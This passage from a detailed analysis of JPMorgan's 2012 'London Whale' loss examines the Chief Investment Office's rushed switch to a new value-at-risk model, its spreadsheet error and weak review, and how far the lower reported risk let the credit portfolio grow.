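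Preparing for Basel 2.5 rules that would raise RWA is nearly the same as trying to keep RWA down, so the Basel 2.5 explanation differs little from the capital motive. Evidence that the old model was wrong would be a better defence of the change.

### The year without exceptions

Hagan had an argument of that kind. The bank's 95% VaR, he said, had gone a whole year without an exception, meaning a day on which the loss was larger than the VaR. A sound 95% VaR should have about 12 exceptions in 250 trading days. If the days are independent, the chance of having none is

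0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000027

or about 3 in a million. He concluded that the VaR must overstate the risk.

This is statistically sound, and it allows a rough estimate of the overstatement. A VaR that losses exceed on 1.2% of days would go a year without an exception about one time in 20. If losses follow a normal distribution, that VaR is 37% higher than a true 95% VaR. A year with no exceptions therefore supports a cut of at least 27%. It doesn't support any particular cut beyond that, because a VaR two or five times too high would also probably produce no exceptions.

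The calculation assumes that each day has the same chance of an exception. But exceptions cluster in turbulent periods, and the bank's method was slow to reflect a return to calm. If volatility had fallen to two-thirds of its average in the sample, the expected number of exceptions would drop to fewer than two a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about 18%. This overstatement of risk would be an ordinary result of historical simulation and would disappear as the turbulent days dropped out of the sample.

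A bigger difficulty for Hagan's argument is that JPMorgan Chase did report exceptions in 2011. It reported that it lost money on 27 of 260 days, and that the loss exceeded the VaR on three of them. Hagan may have meant a different twelve months or a different figure. Three exceptions would still be surprisingly few. About 13 were expected, and the chance of three or fewer is about 9 in 10,000, so at first sight his argument still holds.

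JPMorgan's comparison of VaR with its daily results is problematic because VaR covers only price changes on existing positions, while the daily results also included brokerage commissions, underwriting fees, mortgage fees and interest income. The bank earned this income on most days whatever the market did, which cushioned its losses. It is hard to see how else it could have made money on 233 days out of 260, when price changes alone should produce a loss on about half of them.

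The annual report contains enough to estimate the size of the cushion. The bank lost money on 27 days and made more than $200 million on seven. Suppose that daily results followed a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, in millions of dollars. A loss on 27 days out of 260 means that zero lies 1.26 standard deviations below the mean, and seven days above $200 million mean that $200 million lies 1.93 standard deviations above it:

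m = 1.26s

200 − m = 1.93s

Adding the two equations gives 200 = 3.19s, so s is about $62.7 million and m about $79 million. Without the average daily income of $79 million, the 95% VaR would be 1.645 × $62.7 million, or about $103 million. The bank's average VaR for 2011 was $101 million.

By this estimate the bank's VaR was about right, and it had few exceptions because it was comparing a forecast of trading losses with a total that included fees. On an average day, the bank had to do $180 million worse than usual to record an exception. Under the normal distribution that should happen about once in two years, so three exceptions in a year were, if anything, too many. The estimate is rough because fees vary from day to day, as do profits from trades opened and closed within a day. Both add to the standard deviation, but VaR doesn't measure them. The true VaR could therefore have been somewhat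 below $103 million, but the low count of exceptions is no longer evidence that it was.

Even if the bank's total VaR was too high, that would not show that the SCP's was. The total combined the results of a large investment bank, a mortgage business and the CIO, and it could have been too high because of any of them, or because the model gave too little credit for diversification between them. Testing the SCP's VaR required comparing the portfolio's own daily gains and losses with a VaR for the portfolio alone. Its yearly profits could not replace that comparison. According to the bank's July 2012 presentation, the SCP made about $2 billion from 2007 to 2011 and was profitable every year, but that averages only about $1.6 million per trading day. A portfolio with that record could easily have had 13 exceptions a year.

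Even if Hagan was also right about the portfolio, the simplest remedy for a VaR that is 37% too high is to divide it by 1.37 and reconsider the limit. His argument doesn't favour any particular new model or give a reason to hurry. If the old model had been too conservative for a year, it was no more so in the third week of January. The difference was that the CIO had now broken its limit.

### The decision to build and the rush to adopt

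Much of the disagreement about motive comes from treating the model change as one decision. Work on the new model began in August 2011, so the four-day breach in January 2012 can't have prompted it. The breach does fit the timing of the switch to the new model on 30 January, which Metrick, for example, describes as the CIO's response to the breach.

The task force's chronology is the main evidence for why the bank decided to build the model. The dates come from the bank, but other departments had to review the project, so inventing dates would have been risky. The dates also fit the VaR figures. The CIO's VaR never rose above $80 million in 2011, so if the limit was already $95 million, the unit had no breach to fix while Hagan was working on the model. The order to cut RWA is also a doubtful cause, since the bank dates it to late 2011, probably after the work had begun. Basel 2.5 remains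 the most likely reason, along with a general wish to keep capital requirements down.

Martin-Artajo sent his email of 22 December between the two decisions, when the model already existed, so it can't explain the model's origin. It shows that the head of the trading team regarded model changes as a source of savings and had a figure for each of them. Those savings gave the CIO a reason to want this model approved, though VaR's share of them was small. The presentation of 18 January is relevant to the dispute over the capital models but hardly to the VaR limit, even though it dates from the week of the breach.

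The January emails and the temporary limits are evidence about the model's adoption, where the Senate's reading is much stronger. The staff knew how far the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR. They presented it as the way to end the breach, and the bank's top managers set a deadline that depended on it. If the model had raised the VaR, JPMorgan might well have gone on developing it for Basel 2.5, but it is very hard to believe that anyone would have wanted it in use by 31 January, with the CIO already over its limit.

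Another test is whether the bank made the same change elsewhere. The task force described the new model as one for synthetic credit in the CIO. The investment bank had its own credit derivatives desk, so if the old method measured such positions badly, the bank had a reason to re-examine it there too. The task force's July presentation mentions no such effort. The two desks held different positions, so there may have been a good technical reason for treating them differently, but a correction needs more justification when it applies only to the portfolio that has just broken its limit.

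Whether this was manipulation depends on how the word is defined. There is little evidence that anyone designed a false model in 2011, but there is strong evidence, some of it from the bank itself, that the CIO used a pending model change to avoid reducing its positions. People can rush a model into use for a bad reason and still believe it is better. When JPMorgan raised the firmwide limit on 23 January, the reviewers had eight days left to decide whether the new model was better.

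## The new model: its design, its approval and its errors

The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million on Thursday 26 January 2012 to $66 million on Friday 27 January because the bank switched to a new model. The bank's reviewers approved the model on Monday 30 January and backdated the approval to Friday. By the variance formula in the previous section, the change reduced the whole bank's VaR from about $156 million, which was above the temporary limit of $140 million, to about $106 million, which was below the usual limit of $125 million.

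The fullest account of the model is an appendix to the task force's final report, and much of it embarrasses the bank. The Senate investigators added emails and an interview with Hagan.

### Hagan's design

Hagan was a mathematician, well known among quantitative analysts for his work on interest-rate options, but he had never designed a VaR model. He reported to the trading side of the CIO and not to its risk managers, so his bosses were the people whose limit depended on the model. According to the task force, he asked for more support and didn't get enough.

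He derived the 95% model in about two months from a model that used 99%, the confidence level that regulators use. The two models can share most of their calculations, because a modeller can take both figures from the same list of 264 hypothetical results. Scaling one figure to get the other is riskier, because the right ratio depends on the distribution. The 95% VaR is 71% of the 99% VaR under a normal distribution, but only 52% under Student's t with three degrees of freedom. With either method, a mistake in the list affects both figures.

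The task force's description of the model's errors shows roughly how the model worked. For each past day, it used hazard rates, which are the yearly default rates implied by the price of protection. If protection costs 120 basis points a year and a defaulted bond would still be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller loses 60 cents per dollar insured in a default, so the implied hazard rate is 1.2% divided by 0.6, or 2% a year. To price tranches, the model also needed an estimate of how strongly defaults cluster, which the market calls correlation. (This differs from the correlation between daily price moves in the two-index book.) The model calculated the relative change in these inputs from one day to the next, applied it to their current values and priced the contracts again. The difference in price was the hypothetical gain or loss.

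This design is reasonable. Repricing the contracts matters for tranches, because their sensitivity to spreads changes as spreads move. Using relative changes is also normal, but it was convenient in January 2012. Spreads had narrowed since the autumn, so the same percentage change meant a smaller absolute move.

Early in the project, the CIO considered and rejected the model that the investment bank already used for its own credit derivatives. The investment bank traded many customised tranches and had to represent them by combinations of indices and individual companies, whereas the SCP held standard contracts with their own prices. This was a fair technical reason, but it meant that the bank passed over a model whose existing users might have noticed if its figures suddenly halved, and chose one that only a single analyst understood well.

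### What the reviewers checked

The Model Review Group, which was independent of the CIO, had to approve the model before the bank could use it. Its reviewers focused on the method and on test results that the CIO supplied. They paid much less attention to whether the spreadsheets implemented the method correctly, and the worst mistakes turned out to be in the spreadsheets.

The backtesting covered only some of the roughly 42 trading days in a two-month period. Over 42 days, a sound 95% VaR should have about two exceptions, and a VaR half the correct size would have about nine. If losses follow a normal distribution, the chance of the halved VaR having two or fewer is less than 1 in 200, so testing every day could have exposed the halving. If only 20 days were tested, the expected numbers would be one and four, and the halved VaR would have two or fewer exceptions about one time in five.

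Even a test over the full two months could not have shown reliably whether the new figure was, for example, 20% too low. A VaR with that error would have about four exceptions in 42 days, but an accurate model has four or more about one time in six. The test could detect a very large error, but it could not show that the new model was better than the old one, which was the reason for the change.

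Hagan told the reviewers that the CIO lacked the data for a longer test. This is a weak excuse. To test a historical simulation on a past day, the bank needs the positions it held that day and market prices for the 264 days before. The bank had already been using positions and prices to calculate VaR with the old model. Putting the data into the form the new model required may well have been tedious, but a test would have been worth a few weeks' delay.

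The reviewers also didn't compare the new model with the old one. CIO staff had evidently made some comparison, since they forecast in January that VaR would fall by 44%, but nobody seems to have asked them to explain the fall. An explanation would have shown how much of it came from each source, such as using relative changes or repricing the tranches. Any unexplained part would have been a reason to look for mistakes.

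The comparison could have begun with a position simple enough to check by hand. If a contract loses $1 million for every basis point of widening, and the spread's daily changes have a standard deviation of 4 basis points, the 95% VaR should be close to $6.6 million. If a model gives $3.3 million, anyone can tell that it is wrong by doing this calculation, even without understanding tranches.

### The approval

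While the new model was still under review, it produced strange figures for 16 to 18 January. In explaining them, Hagan disclosed that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers recognised that this process was "error prone" and "not easily scalable".

The reviewers approved the model anyway, with action plans that required the CIO to automate the calculation and re-examine the quality of its price data. The automation was supposed to happen at about the same time as the approval, although the task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking this possible. The CIO never automated the calculation, and neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether it had. Conditional approval can work if somebody stops the model when the conditions are not met, but the CIO had full use of the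 model from the first day and so had little reason to finish the work.

The firmwide limit increase was about to expire, and the CIO was also pressing for a quick decision. In an email, Martin-Artajo urged that the CIO "keep the pressure" on the reviewers. Traders often press reviewers, so the email alone proves little, but the task force found some evidence that the pressure had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems. This admission is damaging because the task force otherwise tended to attribute the failure to carelessness.

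Backdating the approval from Monday to Friday was probably less serious than it looks. Banks calculate VaR after the close of trading, so staff would have produced Friday's figure over the weekend or on Monday, when the approval arrived. But the backdating did mean that the CIO avoided another day above its temporary limit of $105 million.

In January the bank copied its supervisor, the OCC, on internal emails about the breach and the coming model. The OCC later criticised the bank's management of its models, but it asked no questions at the time. It may have thought the model did not need its attention because the bank would use it for its own limits, not for calculating capital. Even so, a unit that had just exceeded its limit expected the new model to cut its measured risk by 44%, and asking where that reduction came from might have prompted the comparison that the reviewers had skipped.

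In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase announced that the board's own review had recommended that its risk committee receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to large breaches of limits. The Chief Investment Office's breach in January 2012 and the new model that ended it would have belonged in these reports.

### Running the model by hand

Dolfing (2024), who retells the case as a failed technology project, rightly stresses the manual copying. As an example with invented rates, if a calculation requires ten copying steps a day and a careful person gets each one wrong once in 200 times, about one day in 20 will contain a mistake. Over the 70 or so trading days that the new model was in use, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 97%. Much lower error rates would still make a mistake likely.

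A copying mistake usually affects only one day, but a wrong formula stays until somebody finds it. The task force reported that staff changed formulas and code frequently, without enough control over the changes. After a few weeks of such changes, the model in use is no longer quite the one that was approved, and it is hard to find out which version produced which day's VaR.

The reviewers believed that the CIO priced its tranches with Numerix, a commercial package that the bank had already approved. For at least some of the calculation, the CIO instead used a set of pricing tools called West End, which the reviewers had neither examined nor approved. The substitution may have made little difference to the results, but it shows that the reviewers had not followed even one tranche through the calculation, because they would have noticed the different tools.

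The task force also reported that some tranches traded so rarely that the CIO's data repeated the same price for several days, which made them look less volatile than they were. The effect depends on the length of the gaps. If a price updates every third day, two days show no change and the third shows all three days' movement. For a position held on its own, and assuming a normal distribution, the average loss on the worst 12.5% of days is then about 6% too high. If the price updates only every tenth day, there are too few losing days to fill the worst 12.5%, and the average is 39% too low. For a tranche with a hedge, stale prices can also raise VaR by making the hedge look less effective. The CIO sometimes estimated the moves of rarely traded contracts from those of busier ones, but not consistently, so the net effect is unknown.

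The CIO's risk managers might have caught some of these mistakes, but according to the task force, they saw themselves more as consumers of the model than as people responsible for it. That left Hagan, who worked for the traders, best placed to find mistakes in his own work.

IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, admitting to "sloppy implementation" in July 2012, but he didn't explain the mistakes then. The most famous mistake came to light only after the bank decided in May to abandon the model.

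### Dividing by the sum

To measure a relative change, a modeller has to choose what to divide by. Dividing by the old value is the everyday method, but it treats rises and falls differently. A hazard rate that goes from 2.00% to 2.10% has risen by 5%, and if it goes back to 2.00% it has fallen by 4.76%. Hagan meant to divide by the average of the two values, which gives the same size of change in both directions. For the rise from 2.00% to 2.10%, the calculation should have been

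(2.10 − 2.00) / ((2.10 + 2.00) / 2) = 0.10 / 2.05 = 4.88%

The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead:

(2.10 − 2.00) / (2.10 + 2.00) = 0.10 / 4.10 = 2.44%

The error is always a factor of two because the average of two numbers is half their sum. The factor is the same whatever the size or direction of the change, or the level of the rate. That made the error harder to spot, since every change was plausible and had the right sign.

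Dividing by the sum can work if the next step allows for it. If d is the result of the division, multiplying the old rate by (1 + d)/(1 − d) gives the new rate exactly. In the example, 2.00% × 1.0244/0.9756 is 2.10%. The error arises when the next step treats d as an ordinary percentage change and raises a rate of 2.00% to only 2.05%. A reviewer could have found the mismatch by putting a known pair of rates through the spreadsheet and checking whether it reproduced the second rate.

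If the portfolio's value moves in proportion to its inputs, halving every input halves the VaR exactly. Each of the 264 hypothetical results is half its proper size, so the same 33 days are still the worst and their average is also halved. The correlations between inputs don't change, because all the inputs shrink by the same factor. In the two-index book, VaR fell because a higher correlation made the hedge look better, but the spreadsheet error would have had the same effect on a book with no hedges.

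The result is different if the error affects only some of the inputs. The task force could not establish whether it was present for every instrument. In the two-index book, suppose that the spreadsheet halves the moves of the second index and leaves the first alone. The variance formula becomes

σ² = 64 + 16 − 64ρ = 80 − 64ρ

With a correlation of 0.6, halving one side of this book lowers its VaR by only 10%, from $11.8 million to $10.6 million. With a correlation of 0.9, it raises the VaR from $5.9 million to $7.8 million, because the hedge now seems to cover only half of the position it protects. The VaR rises whenever the correlation is above 0.75. In a book as heavily hedged as the SCP, a partial error could have raised or lowered the VaR, by a small or a large amount.

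Tranches complicate this further because their value doesn't move in proportion to spreads. If losses accelerate as spreads widen, a position might lose $25 million when spreads widen by 10 basis points and $60 million when they widen by 20, so halving the move cuts the loss by 58%. If losses slow down instead, the position might lose $15 million and $20 million, and halving the move cuts the loss by only 25%.

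There is no good evidence that anyone introduced the error deliberately, and typing a sum instead of an average is an easy mistake. People are more likely to find a mistake when its result surprises them, and this one helped produce the large fall in VaR that everyone expected. If it had doubled the VaR instead, the CIO would have gone further over its limit and somebody would probably have searched the spreadsheets that week.

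### How much of the fall was an error

Hagan told the Senate investigators that his model typically gave a VaR about 20% lower than the old one. Staff forecast a fall of 44% in January, and the actual fall was 50%. One possible reading is that the design lowered VaR by about 20% and mistakes caused the rest of the fall. The table shows how large the effect of the errors must have been under this and other assumptions.

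| Reduction due to the design | CIO's VaR without errors ($ million) | Further reduction due to errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 50% |
| 20% (Hagan's typical figure) | 106 | 37.5% |
| 44% (the staff forecast) | 74 | 11% |
| 50% | 66 | None |

The 44% forecast may not show the effect of the design alone. If staff produced it by running spreadsheets that already divided by the sum, it includes the error. The task force couldn't determine when the error entered the calculation. If that happened after 27 January, the first day's halving must have come entirely from the design or other mistakes.

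If Hagan was right that the design also lowered VaR, the error does not explain the whole fall, even though the formula was off by a factor of two and VaR fell by the same factor. A 20% reduction from the design and a full halving from the error would together have lowered VaR by 60%, to $53 million, rather than by half.

The difference could come from the rest of the CIO. The new model applied only to synthetic credit, while the $132 million also covered the CIO's securities. If the securities had a VaR of about $43 million and their results were uncorrelated with the SCP's, the SCP's own VaR was about $125 million before the change. A 60% cut would reduce that to $50 million, and combining it with the securities would give $66 million, the figure the CIO reported. Many other combinations fit equally well, so this is only one possible explanation.

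No public source shows how much of the fall in VaR came from the new model's design and how much from the spreadsheet error. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but that the exact amount was unclear. It did not conclude that the error had halved the VaR itself. Running the corrected spreadsheets on the positions of 27 January would settle the question, but the bank has never published a figure from such a run.

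### What the error did not cause

The bank calculates its losses from its positions and their current prices. VaR is a forecast and has no part in that calculation, and a correct formula would not have changed the price of any contract in the SCP. Popular accounts nevertheless blame the spreadsheet for the $6.2 billion loss, and press coverage encouraged this. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, for instance, attributes the masking of more than $6 billion in losses to errors in the VaR model.

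The error could have contributed to the loss only by letting the traders hold or add positions that the limit would otherwise have ruled out. If the spreadsheets had been correct and VaR had fallen by Hagan's typical 20%, the CIO would have reported about $106 million, above its usual limit of $95 million and slightly above the temporary one. The bank's total would have been about $134 million, and its limit was due to return to $125 million after 31 January. Dimon and Hogan would then have had to raise the limit again or make the CIO sell. Since they had already raised it once, it is far from certain that they would have required a sale.

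## How the portfolio grew while reported risk stayed low

Under the new model, the CIO's VaR on 27 January was $66 million, and the limit returned to $95 million when the temporary increase ended. The CIO could now make the same positions 44% larger without breaching the limit, whereas under the old model it would have had to cut them by 28%. The bank's senior managers had openly approved higher limits in January, but an increase of this size now needed no approval because it did not require a limit above $95 million.

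The bank didn't act on a recommendation to cut the CIO's VaR limit to $70 million, and even that cut would have been too small to offset the new model. If the new model halves the VaR of a given portfolio, the old limit of $95 million is equivalent to $47.5 million on the new model. A $70 million limit on the new model allows as much risk as $140 million on the old one, which is 47% more than the CIO's managers had originally agreed to.

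### Three times the notional, almost the same VaR

The SCP's net notional rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to about $157 billion at the end of March 2012. On 23 March, Drew told the traders to stop, so they had added the $106 billion in 57 trading days, or nearly $1.9 billion a day. The traders were following the CIO's plan to offset its positions instead of selling them. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* notes that this plan relied on similar indices hedging each other.

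A hedged book's notional can triple without its risk tripling. The two VaR models gave different estimates of how much the risk had grown. A chart in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) shows the new model's figures below the CIO's $95 million limit after the switch and the old model's well above it.

| Date | Old model ($ million) | New model ($ million) | Ratio |
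|---|---|---|---|
| 26 and 27 January | 132 | 66 | 2.0 |
| Average for the first quarter | 129 | 67 | 1.9 |
| 6 April | 192 | 68 | 2.8 |

Between late January and 6 April, the old model's VaR rose by 45% and the new model's by 3%. To meet the $95 million limit, the CIO would have had to halve the portfolio under the old model, but under the new one it could have made the portfolio 40% larger. The recommended limit of $70 million would have made no difference on 6 April, because the new model's VaR was $2 million below it.

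The spreadsheet error can't explain why the two models' VaR figures diverged. If dividing by the sum had halved every hypothetical result, the ratio between them would have stayed the same as the portfolio grew. The new model must have assigned very little risk to the positions that the traders added after January. They were adding hedges, which the new model may have rated as more effective than the old one did. Staff were also changing the spreadsheets often, and a change in February or March could have lowered the VaR again. Or the traders may have favoured positions that the new model scored as safe, even if unintentionally, a bias that Ju and Pearson had described in 1998.

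*A factor-model approach*, a published reconstruction of the portfolio, independently estimated the SCP's one-day 99% VaR at $339 million for 23 March, when the traders stopped trading. Under the normal distribution it assumes, that is a 95% VaR of about $240 million. The old model's $192 million is 20% below this, and the new model's $68 million is 72% below it. The comparison is rough, because the bank's figures covered the whole CIO and came from historical simulation. The reconstruction used relative changes in spreads, as Hagan's model did, so that choice probably doesn't explain the new model's low figure. The old model, which Hagan had said was too conservative, was probably understating risk by the spring.

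### The daily losses against the two forecasts

The daily losses used here are those the CIO reported internally at the time. They depend on the traders' own valuations of the portfolio, which the bank later found too favourable. Correcting those valuations added about $660 million to the first-quarter loss.

On 30 March, the last trading day of the quarter, the CIO reported a loss of $319 million. According to Financial Advisor magazine, it lost $415 million on 10 April, the first trading day after the press had reported on the portfolio. Both losses exceeded the VaR under either model. The 10 April loss was about six times the new model's VaR and a little over twice the old model's.

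How unusual the $415 million loss on 10 April was depends on the forecast. If results follow a normal distribution, the old model's VaR implies a loss that large about once in 21 years, while the reconstructed portfolio would lose that much about once in two years. Under the new model, the loss was a move of ten standard deviations, which should essentially never happen.

These two days were the worst part of a long run of losses. On 10 May JPMorgan announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March, an average of $74 million a day over roughly 27 trading days. That average exceeded the new model's VaR, which losses should exceed on only one day in 20. Some of the $2 billion was first-quarter losses recognized late, but subtracting the full $660 million correction still leaves an average of about $50 million a day.

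The averages give a rough estimate of the number of exceptions if daily results were normally distributed around one of them, with a standard deviation implied by either the old or the new VaR. Between 9 and 15 of the 27 days would then have been exceptions under the new model, and no more than about 4 under the old one. A sound 95% VaR model should produce one or two over that period. The old model may have understated risk somewhat, but the new one was clearly failing within six weeks.

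Exceptions in February and March are much harder to count. Before 30 March, the CIO had reported losses of only about $400 million for the quarter, or $6.5 million a day, and nobody can say on which days the missing $660 million should have appeared. Banks rely on backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with reported results, to find out whether a new model is wrong. In this case, the forecasts came from a faulty spreadsheet, and the results depended on valuations by the traders whose risk the bank was trying to measure. Someone comparing the two in early March could easily have concluded that the model was working.

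### The other warnings

JPMorgan also used measures other than VaR to limit the CIO's risk, and those didn't fall in January. Senate investigators found that the CIO exceeded its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times from January through April.

The largest jump was in the Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM), which rose from $1.97 billion to $6.3 billion in seven weeks. CRM covers a year of severe stress and is normally much larger than a one-day VaR, so the two can be compared by direction but not directly by size. CRM, which was designed for credit portfolios like this one, more than tripled while the CIO's new VaR hardly moved.

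Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, dismissed the new CRM figures as "garbage". He had some reason to suspect a mistake, because the measure had tripled in seven weeks. But the bank's quantitative researchers investigated the increase and attributed it to the portfolio, which had added about $33 billion of long-risk positions between January and February. By contrast, no one at the bank had looked for errors when VaR suddenly halved a few weeks earlier.

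Regulators also used CRM to set capital requirements. Each dollar of CRM added $12.50 to risk-weighted assets, so an increase of $4.3 billion would add about $54 billion. That was more than four times the $13 billion reduction Martin-Artajo had proposed in December. If the figure was right, the CIO's plan to save capital by adding offsetting positions had badly failed.

The final loss of $6.2 billion was close to the CRM figure of $6.3 billion, but this is largely a coincidence. CRM estimates a loss so severe that it should occur about once in a thousand years, and it doesn't forecast what will happen to a portfolio that is too big to sell. CRM was useful as a warning because it rose as the positions grew.

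The CIO also had a limit on CS01, the change in a portfolio's value when every credit spread widens by one basis point. The portfolio was over this limit from January, and by April it exceeded the limit by more than 1,000%. The CIO's risk managers considered the measure unsuitable for the portfolio and wanted to replace it.

They had a reasonable technical argument that CS01 can overstate the risk of a hedged portfolio. Suppose a trader sells protection on $4 billion of an investment-grade index with a spread of 100 basis points, and buys protection on $1 billion of a high-yield index with a spread of 400. Suppose also that each $1 billion of either index gains or loses $450,000 per basis point. If all spreads widen by one basis point, the trader loses $1.8 million on the first position and gains $450,000 on the second, so the CS01 is a loss of $1.35 million. Yet high-yield spreads usually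 move further, so the trader may be well hedged. If both spreads widen by 10%, which is 10 basis points for the investment-grade index and 40 for the high-yield index, the trader loses $18 million on the first position and gains the same amount on the second.

The 10% measure is more realistic in this example, but it has a serious weakness as a limit. If the trader makes both positions ten times larger, a 10% widening still produces a result of zero, while the CS01 loss rises to $13.5 million. CS01 was a crude measure of the SCP's risk, but it changed when the traders enlarged both sides of a hedge. The CIO could reasonably have added a better measure, but treating the CS01 limit as obsolete while the book was growing this quickly was much harder to justify.

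The CIO also exceeded its stress loss limits and stop-loss levels. A stress limit caps the loss a portfolio would take in a chosen scenario, such as a repeat of a past crisis. A stop-loss level applies to losses that have already happened, and exceeding it is supposed to make the traders and their managers reconsider the position. The stop-loss check relied on the traders' valuations, so understating the losses delayed the warning.

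The bank had no limit on concentration, the share of a market that one portfolio could hold, and this was probably the most important omission. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, pointed out that the total notional of the Series 9 investment-grade index grew by more than 50% in three months. A limit based on the size of the market, or on the number of days it would take to sell, would have measured the problem directly, and a better estimate of correlation could not easily have justified removing it.

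The Levy Institute, an economics research centre, doubts that bad faith explains the bank's conduct. It thinks JPMorgan was too large and complex for management to have a clear idea of the SCP's real condition. This is plausible for top executives, who didn't receive most of the breach reports and saw the portfolio only as part of a much bigger unit, but less convincing for the CIO itself. The CIO's risk managers knew about the breaches and had explanations for them, and the bank's researchers had told the unit why CRM was rising.

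### Attempts to change the other measures

The CIO treated some of these measures as it had treated VaR. During the argument over how the bank should calculate its capital, a senior manager in the unit wrote, "We need to win on the methodology." This doesn't prove that he thought the CIO's method was wrong, since he could have written the same thing if he sincerely believed that a model exaggerated the unit's risk. But the CIO had a large financial interest in the outcome, and it was adding positions before the argument was settled.

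Hagan also suggested lowering the capital figure by sorting the SCP's trades between two models to get the lowest total. Under Basel 2.5, a bank used CRM for tranches and the positions that hedged them, and the incremental risk charge for other credit positions. The incremental risk charge covers losses from defaults and credit downgrades. An index position could go into either group, depending on whether it hedged a tranche.

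An example with invented figures shows how much the sorting can matter. A bank holds a tranche with a CRM charge of $100 million and two index positions, A and B. Including A in CRM would lower the charge by $60 million, while including B would raise it by $50 million. The other model charges $20 million for each index position.

| Positions in CRM with the tranche | CRM charge ($ million) | Other charge ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
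|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B only | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Neither | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The bank can report anything from $60 million to $170 million for the same three positions. A portfolio of 100 positions can be split in more than a million trillion trillion ways, and a computer can search for a split that gives a very low total.

Some sorting is unavoidable, because the rules require the bank to decide which positions are hedges. Putting A with the tranche makes sense, since A offsets the tranche's risk. But if the bank decides by comparing totals, it will keep the positions that lower CRM and move out the ones that raise it, even when they belong to the same strategy. The combined figure can then be too low even if each model is sound.

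By the spring, the CIO had objected to its VaR, CRM and CS01, and each change it favoured would have made the portfolio look safer or cheaper to hold. This pattern strengthens the case that the CIO wanted the new VaR model because it lowered reported risk, whereas replacing a single outdated measure might simply have been an attempt to improve risk management.

### How far the new model caused the loss

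Days after JPMorgan announced an initial $2 billion loss, experts were already arguing about whether VaR was partly to blame, according to *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, a Risk.net article from May 2012.

The Senate investigators took the second view and concluded that the portfolio couldn't have tripled without the new model. Dimon nearly agreed, testifying that the model had allowed the CIO to take more risk. His testimony deserves some weight because he had helped to set the firmwide limit and was admitting a failure in his own bank. But it supports a weaker claim than the investigators made, because the model could have allowed more risk even if the traders would otherwise have found another way to take it.

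The CIO's response to other risk measures makes it doubtful that the VaR limit would have stopped it from adding to the portfolio. It exceeded its CS01 limit for months without cutting the portfolio, and it disputed CRM when CRM rose. The bank had also raised the VaR limit on request in January. If managers would have raised it again in February, the new model did not affect the portfolio's size.

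Unlike CS01 breaches, breaches of the firmwide VaR limit went to Dimon and the operating committee. The formula used earlier for the January breach gives an estimate of the VaR they would have seen on 6 April. With the old model's $192 million for the CIO and the rest of the bank unchanged, the whole bank's VaR would have been about $209 million, or 67% above the $125 million limit. With the new model's $68 million, it was about $107 million.

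In January, Dimon and Hogan raised the firmwide VaR limit by $15 million for eight days because they expected a new model to bring VaR back under the old limit. Without that model, they would have had to keep raising the limit for more than two months, eventually by over $80 million, without knowing when they could stop. They might have done so, but it seems more likely that one of them would have asked what the CIO was buying. In February, the portfolio was smaller than it later became, and its losses were much smaller.

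If the bank had enforced the $95 million limit on the old model, the CIO would have held about half of its eventual portfolio. Its loss would then have been about $3.1 billion if losses were proportional to position size. It could have been as low as $1.5 billion if the loss came mainly from the cost of selling, which grows faster than the position. The model change may therefore have accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the actual loss if the limit would otherwise have held, and for none of it if the bank would have kept raising the limit.

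The investigators' claim that the growth would have been impossible without the new model is therefore too strong. The model removed the one warning that was sure to reach the chief executive, which probably made the loss larger, but it didn't create the traders' strategy or make the other limits ineffective.

### Why neither VaR came near $6.2 billion

The old model's one-day VaR of $192 million was only 3% of the eventual loss. Much of the difference arises because the VaR covers one day, while the loss built up over several months. If daily results are independent, VaR grows with the square root of time, so a five-month VaR (about 105 trading days) is a little over ten times the one-day figure. That gives about $700 million on the new model and $2 billion on the old one, which is still only a third of the actual loss.

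The square-root rule assumes that gains and losses come at random and partly cancel out, which isn't true when the market knows that one holder has to sell. According to the CFA Institute, hedge funds on the other side of the trades worked out the size of Iksil's positions and realised that he couldn't get out easily. At one point in the second quarter, insuring $10 million of debt through the index cost $121,000, while insuring the same 121 companies separately cost $131,000. The SCP's sales of protection had helped make the index unusually cheap, so other traders could buy protection on the index, sell it on the individual companies and wait for the gap to close.

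If the index spread rose by those 10 basis points, a seller of protection on $100 billion of the index would lose roughly $500 million, assuming about five years of remaining payments. The price would only have to return to where it would have been without the seller, even if no company defaulted and credit conditions didn't worsen.

The cost of closing a position grows with the square of its size. Suppose that buying back protection on $1 billion of an index widens its spread by 0.2 basis points, and that each $1 billion of the position loses $500,000 per basis point of widening. Closing a $50 billion position widens the spread by 10 basis points in total, or an average of 5 over the course of the trades. The position loses $25 million per basis point, so closing it costs $125 million. A $150 billion position loses $75 million per basis point, and the average widening is 15 basis points,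 so closing it costs $1,125 million.

| Position ($ billion) | One-day 95% VaR ($ million) | Cost of closing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 165 | 125 |
| 150 | 494 | 1,125 |

The VaR in the table assumes that the spread's daily changes have a standard deviation of 4 basis points. Tripling the position triples the VaR but makes the cost of closing it nine times as large. A bank that watches only VaR will see risk grow only in proportion to the position, even if its model is perfect.

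Hedging widens the gap between a book's VaR and the loss from closing it. To close the two-index book used earlier, the trader has to sell protection on one index, which narrows its spread, and buy it on the other, which widens its spread. Both movements cause losses, because the hedge only works when the spreads move together. If each index moves by an average of 5 basis points while the trader closes the book, the book loses $10 million on each side, or $20 million in total. Its one-day VaR is only $5.9 million with a correlation of 0.9, and would be zero with a correlation of 1.

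A stress test of correlations might have made the bank more cautious. The one in *A factor-model approach* raised the SCP's VaR by more than 80%. But such a test still measures only the loss from one bad day, and it assumes the positions stay the same. The paper leaves the size of the positions relative to the market to another model.

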